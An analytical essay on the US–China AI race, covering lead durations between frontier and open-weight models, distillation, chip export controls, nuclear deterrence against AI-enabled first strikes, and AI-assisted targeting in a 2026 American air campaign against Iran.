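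### Is uncertainty or speed the greater danger?

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about which part of the race governments should fear most. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks it is the period before AGI, when states know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. They therefore assume the worst, and one might strike early rather than risk facing a stronger enemy later. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

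Kreps therefore argues that a fast race could be safer than a slow one if governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, the scale of computing and similar signals. She also thinks AGI itself could reduce misunderstandings, because rivals could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would play out and might at least work from similar forecasts.

Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, thinks the speed is itself the danger. Companies that once held models for months before release now give outside testers days or weeks, which he attributes partly to competition. Speed also leaves governments little time to adapt. The Cold War rivals had years to develop theories of deterrence and ways to communicate, but AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled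 to attack on incomplete information.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so a faster race would remove many years of ambiguity. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is even roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, so racing could shorten it only a little, and all the drawbacks Brundage describes would remain.

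Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which a race discourages because, as she recognises, a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. Some companies are revealing more than they used to. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how laboratories allocate compute. But METR's assessment, which came out after this proposal, was redacted, so there are still limits to what Anthropic will let its competitors see.

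Kreps and Brundage both hope to use compute to check what rivals are doing. Brundage has in mind inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, because only a few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. He acknowledges that knowing where the chips are would not be enough, since they can serve many purposes and some developers use them more efficiently than others.

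Anthropic's figures make this problem look worse. The LessWrong user backslashN thinks they are very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. The strongest Claude models may well have taken more than 10^26 operations, since Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its 2026 models. Monitoring might therefore still catch the most ambitious projects, though with less room for error than its supporters thought.

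### When openness makes a race more dangerous

Revealing capabilities might also encourage the corner-cutting that worries Brundage. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that teams in a simple model take more risks the more they know about each other. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found a more mixed result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024).

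In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for better performance. Giving up more raises its chance of winning but also the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. The paper compares races in which capabilities are unknown, in which each competitor knows only its own, and in which everyone knows everyone's.

The results depend on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance improves the chance of winning. To use invented numbers, a competitor that performs 10 percent better might win 52 percent of the time in a race that is not very decisive, and 87 percent of the time in a highly decisive one. More decisive races are usually more dangerous in the model, because a little corner-cutting can greatly improve a competitor's chance of winning. The danger also grows when the loser's carelessness contributes more to the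 risk relative to the winner's.

Learning about a rival's progress can reduce the risk or increase it. A competitor that learns it is far ahead can be careful and still expect to win, and one that learns it is far behind has little to gain by taking risks. But two competitors that learn they are nearly level both have a strong reason to neglect safety. Overall, public information is safer than private information except when the race is highly decisive.

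Anyone who expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage therefore has more reason to worry about openness than someone who expects a gradual competition. However, the disaster in the model is an accident, while Fearon was explaining war. If the United States and China published their capabilities and turned out to be close, they might become less likely to go to war out of false hopes of victory but more likely to release unsafe AI.

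### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

During the Cold War, the United States tried to offset a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence had trouble checking his claim because its U-2 spy planes could photograph only part of the country.

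| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| American forecast of August 1958, for 1960 | 100 |
| The same forecast, for 1961 or 1962 | Perhaps 500 |
| American estimate of September 1961, for that time | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but he did not want to reveal the secret flights that gave him reason to doubt. His administration still accelerated its missile programmes after Sputnik, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. American satellites began returning photographs that August. By the autumn of 1961 they had helped show that the United States was well ahead.

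Fear of a Soviet lead explains only part of the American build-up. The air force and its suppliers had their own reasons to want more missiles, and Kennedy kept expanding the programmes after his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap. But McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The build-up helped give the Americans a real lead, and many historians think that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to reduce it.

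Kreps contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which she describes as visible and countable. But the missile gap arose because Americans could not count Soviet missiles, and it ended once satellites let them. Satellites can also find data centres, but they cannot detect an unreleased model or a better training method. AI companies also have reasons to boast, since they need investors, and a foreign government may struggle to tell a sales pitch from a real advance.

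## How long does a lead last?

If leads in AI never last long, a government might not need to measure a rival's lead exactly. Released models offer some evidence of how long leads last, since anyone can test them and count the months before a follower matches the leader's score.

### The newest estimates

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first matched the open model's score on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to match that score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

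Such figures depend on the date of measurement. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag then grew by a day every day, and it will keep growing that way until a better open model appears.

Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, so open-weight models are not an exact proxy for Chinese ones. When Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models directly, it found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

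Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from a Beijing company. The British AI Security Institute concentrates on hacking in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Date | What the testers compared | Lag |
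|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability of open-weight models (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | 8 months |
| May 2026 | General ability of open-weight models since January (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | 6 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
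| October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 3 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, but CAISI, which included tests that developers could not have seen, put it eight months behind. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems. On an unpublished software test, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a hacking test, V4 Pro scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found the same pattern across 17 tests, with a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

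The answers can differ widely even for a single model, such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But when the British and American institutes tested how well it could break into software, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

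So the lag is probably three to ten months, and closer to ten for tasks that developers cannot prepare for. It has not clearly grown or shrunk since 2023. In hacking, UK AISI saw it narrow from 6–10 months during most of 2025, but warned that followers might not be able to repeat the large jumps that American models made in April 2026. All these figures exclude unreleased models.

### How capability spreads

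Open weights matter most to countries other than the United States and China. The strongest American models are closed, so China learns little about them from the models it can download. But a middle power that can pay for the chips can run an open model a few months behind the frontier without training one itself.

This depends on companies continuing to give their models away, and some have changed their policies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024 but Meta later began backing away from them, and that the Chinese company Baidu abandoned closed models after DeepSeek's success. A Chinese company that took the lead might decide it no longer had much to gain from openness.

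**Published methods** help followers even when the leader publishes little, because once followers know that something works, they know where to put their effort. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. But American companies read Chinese papers too, so published methods do less to close a gap than they seem to.

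**Distillation** is training a model on another model's outputs. It favours the follower much more clearly, since the leader has little to learn from a weaker model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) this way, although about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model.

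Distillation has limits. R1 scored 71.5 percent on a test of graduate-level science. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent after training on R1's outputs, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8 percent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but not ten times less. It may also produce uneven models. The Decoder suggests this could explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, which would make sense if American models had refused to produce the examples Moonshot needed.

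Movement of staff currently helps the United States more than China. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. A hostile immigration policy could quickly change this.

Theft could close the gap overnight, at least for one model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit China. Stolen model weights would be more valuable, because the thief could run the model immediately and might obtain an unreleased one. But the weights would not reveal how to build the next model, so the gap would reopen if the victim kept improving and the thief did not.

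Theft is the only one of these channels that could bring a follower level with the leader. To get ahead, the follower would need better methods of its own or more compute.

### A worked example of catching up

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and tests on a single scale to measure progress over time. It estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

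Suppose a follower has one fifth of the leader's compute, neither side adds any, and every new method reaches both at once. The follower matches today's leader once better algorithms have made up for the missing compute, which takes

ln 5 / ln 6 ≈ 0.90 years,

or about 11 months. The leader will have moved on by then, so the follower stays 11 months behind indefinitely.

Each row below changes one assumption.

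| Change | Time to match today's leader |
|---|---|
| None | 11 months |
| The follower has a tenth of the leader's compute | 15 months |
| New methods reach the follower six months late | 17 months |
| The leader's methods stay secret, and the follower's own improve threefold a year | 18 months |
| Distillation makes the follower's compute go three times as far | 3 months |
| Both sides' compute grows fourfold a year | 6 months |

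Secrecy about methods therefore matters more to how long a lead lasts than halving the follower's compute. Distillation matters more than either, which helps explain why American companies complain about it so much.

The example also roughly matches the real lag. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. With a tenfold gap, shared methods and compute growing fourfold a year on both sides, the follower would be about nine months behind, close to the eight months CAISI measured for DeepSeek. Some of this match is probably luck, because total spending on compute isn't the same as compute used for training, and distillation should have shortened the lag.

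There are two reasons to think the example overstates the follower's position. First, some advances, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, bring larger gains to those with more compute. Second, even if the follower's model were as good as the leader's, the leader could still run five times as many copies.

Now suppose AI speeds up the leader's research so that its algorithms improve 36-fold in a year, which would ordinarily take two years. If the new methods spread at once to a follower with a fifth of the compute, the follower's lag shrinks to about five months, because both sides are moving faster.

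If the leader keeps the new methods to itself while the follower continues to improve sixfold a year, the leader's effective advantage grows from 5 times to 30 times over a year. The follower would then need 23 months to reach the leader's new level. But the usual measure of the lag, how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level, would barely change. It would rise from just under 11 months at the start of the year to a little over 11 months at the end.

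All the estimates in the first table are backward-looking in this way. They are a good guide to the future only while the leader improves at a steady pace, so a roughly constant lag since 2023 is weaker evidence against a breakaway than it appears.

### Chips, secrecy and money

A shortage of compute limits the size of the models that a follower can train. It also slows the search for better methods, since AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. China has received only about 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Its companies have been inventive under these constraints, but Epoch AI doubts that they will innovate faster than rivals with more compute. Google and OpenAI both had plenty of compute when they developed the Transformer, the laws that relate compute to performance, and reasoning models.

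Secrecy can delay followers by denying them outputs to copy. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within five months of the model's announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 was also strong at building such attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI also got GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

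Five months was useful to the defenders. It would not have been long enough to reorganise an army.

Withholding a model also costs the leader revenue that could fund the next one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability, because revenue attracts further investment. Closed companies may also be able to improve their models directly from users' feedback, which a company does not see when its customers run downloaded copies.

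Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Cheap models could also reduce the leaders' income. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

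### American chip controls since 2022

The United States has tried to lengthen China's lag by restricting its access to chips, but has repeatedly changed the rules.

| Date | What the American government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | Extended the ban to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits |
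| December 2024 | Restricted the fast memory that AI chips need, along with more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | Announced the AI diffusion rule, which would have capped chip exports to most of the world |
| April and May 2025 | Required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and dropped the diffusion rule |
| July and August 2025 | Let H20 sales resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
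| December 2025 and January 2026 | Agreed to H200 sales under conditions, in return for 25 percent |

The last change was a large one, since the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power.

Chinese developers provide some of the best evidence that the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Both men have a commercial interest in looser controls, but Tang's remark also reflects badly on Zhipu's products, which makes it more credible.

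But the measured lag is not longer now than it was before the controls began to have an effect. One reason is that Chinese companies could still get advanced chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad.

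This does not show that the controls failed. China might have caught up completely without them, and nobody can observe what would have happened. The controls may also first affect capacities that model rankings don't measure, such as how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run.

In the worked example, with shared methods and fixed compute, each time controls halve the follower's compute, the lag grows by ln 2 / ln 6 years, or about 4.6 months. If compute grows fourfold a year on both sides, a halving adds less than three months. Anthropic hopes for a lead of up to 24 months in 2028. To get a 24-month lead through chips alone, with fixed compute, the United States would need 36 times as much compute as the follower. So a lead that long would probably also require keeping methods secret and stopping distillation, or AI that speeds up the leader's research.

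Epoch AI thinks the gap in capabilities is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. The outlook after that is much less certain. The controls delay China now, but they may also have given it more reason to make its own chips.

### Does adoption matter more than invention?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through their whole economies. In his view, it matters much less which country invents these technologies or dominates the new industries.

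Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the late eighteenth century, France's scientists matched Britain's, but Britain had more mechanics and engineers who could build, repair and adapt iron machinery. Germany led the world in synthetic dyes before 1914, but the United States pulled ahead because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries and trained many mechanical engineers to use them. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan's strength in consumer electronics and memory chips to carry it past the United States. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, helped by universities that trained far more software engineers, and Japan never caught up.

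In each case, what Ding calls skill infrastructure was decisive. It consists of the schools, standards and professional bodies that produce many competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones. He thinks China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it, and that observers who count its patents and papers therefore overestimate its prospects.

Three cases are a small sample, and other factors affected each of them. The United States had a vast domestic market and abundant resources by 1914, and Japan suffered a financial crash after 1990. But Ding's argument about timing doesn't depend on every detail of these cases. If a general-purpose technology takes 30 years to transform an economy, a six-month lead in models is less than 2 percent of that time. Such a lead could easily matter less than a difference in how quickly hospitals and factories change the way they work.

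Michael Horowitz makes a related argument about armed forces in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Under his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Innovations that are expensive but easy to fit into existing forces tend to favour states that are already strong. Those that require deep reorganisation can favour newcomers, which have fewer old habits to give up. Britain, for example, pioneered the aircraft carrier during the First World War, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were making better use of it.

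Whether money or organisation limits a state's use of AI depends on what the state wants to do. Only a few states or companies can afford to train a frontier model. Running a downloaded model is cheap, so the main limit for most users is organisation. In one of UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks, a run that cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the cheapest model got less far.

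Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND argue in *The Real AI Race* (2025) that the United States and China are running several races at once. They are competing to invent the best models, to put AI to use at home, including in national security, and to have the rest of the world build on their technology. The United States could win the first race and lose the others, particularly if its best models are too expensive or too restricted for most countries.

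Mark Leonard expects AI to become a commodity, which is a stronger claim than any of these arguments make. The record supports a weaker version of it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* gives the open model Llama 2 a combined score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, nearly matching the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

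Any given level of AI ability seems to become a commodity within about a year. The most advanced models have not become commodities, because the leading developers keep improving them and customers keep paying for them. Leonard's argument is therefore stronger for tasks that need only a fixed level of ability, such as processing tax returns, than for tasks that need the best models available, such as defending networks.

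### The case that a short lead is enough

Those who expect one state to dominate can accept most of this history and still argue that it doesn't apply to AI, because AI may be able to improve itself and steam engines could not. If it can, a lead of six months could matter more than Britain's lead of several decades, because research gains would compound, as in the earlier example.

The two sides partly disagree about which adopters matter. Ding considers an entire economy, where millions of people have to change how they work. A self-improving lead requires adoption only in the laboratory that built the model. An AI company can use its newest model for research before releasing it, and followers can't distil the model during that time because they can't see its outputs.

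In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from using AI to do AI research were perhaps noticeable but not transformative, and expected that to change within a few years. Companies with more compute can run more copies of better models on their own research, so the gap in capabilities could widen even if the gap in compute did not. Amodei thinks the acceleration had already begun by that summer.

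So far, the lag in released models shows little sign of a breakaway. Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios reported that Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, though its poor results on hacking are consistent with Amodei's estimate. The best argument against a breakaway is that followers have repeatedly caught up with abilities that looked out of reach. However, those abilities never included doing most of the leader's research, which is the best argument that a breakaway could still happen.

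Ding's theory would still apply to what the leader did next, as would Fearon's point that new ideas take time to reach production. We cannot tell from Ding's three cases whether AI could shorten that delay too, for instance by installing itself and training its own users. This is probably their most important limitation.

### What each kind of lag means for other states

If the lag remains short, China can balance against the United States mostly through its own efforts, without having to come first. It can let American companies pay for the expensive experiments and then copy what works. Other countries can hedge cheaply, because the best open-weight models would remain a good fallback if the United States cut them off. Some may do nothing about the American lead because Chinese companies already give them an alternative. This would be buck-passing in effect, even if nobody intends it. An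 American attempt at dominance would have to succeed within months, before the lead disappeared.

A long but steady lag, such as two years, would put more strain on China without making its efforts pointless, because it could still expect to reach any given level of AI capability eventually. Other countries would also face more pressure. A government worried about hackers would have a strong reason to align with the United States, and the option of turning to China would give it less bargaining power. American dominance would then depend on what the United States could do in the two years before China reached the same level.

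A widening lag is the most favourable case for dominance and the hardest for balance-of-power theory. China would have the strongest reason to respond at the start, while it could still make a difference. Later it might reach Brooks and Wohlforth's threshold, beyond which resistance requires too much and achieves too little. Smaller states would have less and less reason to stay on good terms with China as it fell behind. But a government that tracked only the gap in months between released models might see almost no change during the first year, when a response would help most.

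## Does an AI lead become military and political power?

Even a wide and growing AI lead would upset the balance of power only if its holder could do something with it. Jacob Stokes, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could add to the power of Washington or Beijing, or subtract from it:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
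- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

Loss of control would presumably hurt the country that built the system. The political effects could hurt it too. Stokes wants the United States to prepare programmes that cushion AGI's effects on society, to preserve the country's cohesion.

Stokes mainly argues that AGI would not automatically lead to dominance. A government would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and he thinks this could sometimes prove unworkable. For instance, if finding an enemy submarine with AI cost more than building another submarine, the country searching could find every submarine and still lose the arms race.

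### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to turning an AI lead into military dominance. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon illustrates this with North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a great-power ally.

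Fearon compares contests between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. Contests between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win. Economic growth from AI would help a country much less in the second kind of contest than in the first. Even if the American economy became 5.6 times the size of China's, as in the earlier example, the United States could not safely invade China.

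The leader could escape the limit set by nuclear deterrence if AI let it destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept them afterwards. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would leave nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn it and give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. One of their examples of the second is a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide. They argue that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation and so might produce such a technology, but they do not show that any would work.

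Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI could search for submarines by combining sonar readings, magnetic measurements and satellite radar images of faint wakes, while underwater drones followed whatever it found. But seawater blocks most of the signals that work in air, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Missing even one submarine could be disastrous, because it can carry as many as 200 warheads.

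Fearon replies that the defender has many cheap ways to make the attack harder. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and move its submarines into lakes such as Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy vessels cannot follow. It can also deliver bombs without missiles, for example by smuggling them into the attacker's country or sending them by torpedo. American missile defences already appear to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own.

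The attacker also could not rehearse the attack. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together correctly on the first attempt, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance that they would.

### Why 99 percent is not enough

Suppose a country has 200 targets that an attacker must destroy, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is

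0.99^200 ≈ 0.13,

or about 13 percent. On average, two would survive. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Change | Chance that no target survives |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| The defender has 400 targets | 2% |
| The defender has 20 targets | 82% |
| The attacker destroys each target with a 99.9% chance | 82% |
| Half of the risk of failure comes from one flaw that would spare every target | 37% |
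| All of the risk comes from such a flaw | 99% |

The last two rows concern correlated failures, which are likely if the same software picks out most of the targets. With the chance of destroying each target fixed at 99 percent, correlation makes complete success more likely, because failures happen together instead of being spread across many attempts. It also makes failure much worse. If a single flaw causes all the failures, there is a 1 percent chance that all 200 targets will survive.

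These figures assume that the attacker knows its own accuracy. Suppose instead that it believes it has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each target, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender has a decoy that fools the software and cuts this to 90 percent. The chance of destroying every target is then about 74 percent. Improving the rest of the system could not raise it above 90 percent, and the attacker could not find out about the decoy without attacking.

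Missile defence might deal with a few survivors. If each was a truck carrying one single-warhead missile, a defence that stopped 90 percent of the missiles launched would raise the chance that none got through from the original 13 percent to 82 percent. A surviving submarine would be much harder to deal with. If it fired 200 warheads and the defence had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all would be only 13 percent.

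The calculation is least reassuring for countries with small arsenals, including North Korea. But an attacker with an 82 percent chance of success would still face an 18 percent chance that at least one weapon survives, a risk few leaders would accept unless they were desperate.

### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) offers a good answer to Fearon. It argues that a disarming strike has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could change the costs. In its example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so building missiles is cheaper than defending against them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, defence would become cheaper. The leading state could also afford fleets of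 radar satellites and underwater drones to find submarines.

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but his missile-defense illustration needs a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only make an interceptor as cheap as the missile it targets, and decoys could still force the state leading in AI to fire several interceptors for each missile.

Even a tenfold saving may be optimistic. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up between half and 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the spending goes to production, including materials, welding and assembly. Pimpale notes that production also involves a lot of engineering, that expensive components are often expensive because of their own research costs, and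 that military products require more paperwork than commercial ones. These points might bring the saving closer to tenfold, but not to a hundredfold.

The speed of AI progress is a better argument for Pimpale's side than cost. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on LessWrong, observes that earlier advances in nuclear weapons came slowly enough for rivals to adapt, whereas AI might put one state years or decades ahead. It concludes that a nuclear deterrent mainly gives rivals time. China could probably use that time because it has its own AI industry, but Russia and the smaller nuclear powers might not be able to. Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author, also acknowledges that a very fast takeoff could change the calculation.

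For now, the physical and practical obstacles make a disarming strike on China or Russia look very unlikely to succeed. This gives both countries an unusual option for internal balancing. China, for example, could offset part of an American lead in AI by building launchers, decoys and submarines, which a comparison of models or chips would miss. Fearon warns that such an arms race could be costly and dangerous.

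### How much cleverness helps in a conventional war

Most military disputes do not threaten a nuclear power's survival, so an AI lead could still be valuable in them. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects real advantages from such a lead but thinks people overstate them.

His first reason is that predictable behaviour is dangerous in war. If a defender can guard only one of two lines of attack, a general who chooses between them by tossing a coin in private will surprise even a perfect opponent half the time. Many famous victories were also gambles. In 1940 Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if French and British commanders had reacted sooner, they could have encircled the German army. AI might have identified this attack as Germany's best gamble, but the attack would still have been risky.

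Enemies also adapt. In Ukraine, both armies have answered drones with jamming and simple netting. Weisiger expects no AI-guided system to survive for long under the heavy firepower of a war between advanced armies, so an army's effectiveness would depend on how fast it could replace its losses. Fearon similarly suspects that the most important military use of AGI may be to make arms factories more efficient, which would require political and organisational changes as well as good ideas.

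Both think AI could favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and targeting make them easier to hit. An early lead could still bring limited gains, as it has with earlier military technologies. Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

### AI targeting in the war on Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, is the largest test so far of whether an AI lead becomes military power. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, drone and satellite images, and intercepted communications into one picture. Maven also suggests which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. Palantir's system had included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024, so commanders could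 ask for lists of radar stations or missile batteries and rank them by importance.

Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the American campaign against Iran, The Decoder reports. The White House said that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven can cut hours or days of planning to minutes. American officers credited this speed with preventing Iran from rebuilding what it had lost.

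The totals do not show how accurate the AI was or how much it contributed, since the United States could have struck many of these targets without it. Maven was about 60 percent accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. Maven has probably improved since then, but a Ukrainian drone maker told the same outlet that automatic targeting still catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

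On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while Klare puts the figure at over 170, most of them children. The United States had listed the site as a naval facility. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but the note never reached the people choosing targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that officials also ignored warnings in the targeting software that the intelligence was out of date, for the sake of "expediency".

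American officials blamed human error for the Minab strike. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so AI's role remains unresolved. On the available evidence, the failure lay mostly in record-keeping and review. This fits Horowitz's argument that military innovations depend on how well an organisation adapts. A faster system needs records that are updated just as quickly, and it leaves human reviewers less time to notice outdated ones.

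The war supports Weisiger's argument only in part. It shows that AI can help a strong military strike a weaker one very quickly, which he already accepted. It did not test his main claim about war between advanced militaries, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and nothing close to American air power. His point about supply still applies, because Maven could not replace the missiles, even though it could draw up a new target list in minutes.

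In *Losing the War of the Future*, Paul Scharre (2026) of CNAS argues that cheap drones and AI are narrowing the gap between the United States and its enemies, and that Americans will not have the kind of lead they once had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons. If so, a country could be well ahead in frontier models and still lose some of its military advantage. Burdette et al. (2026) of RAND think the American military may have to change important parts of how it operates. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, they advise it to use AI for mass, deception, decentralised command and resistance to cyberattack.

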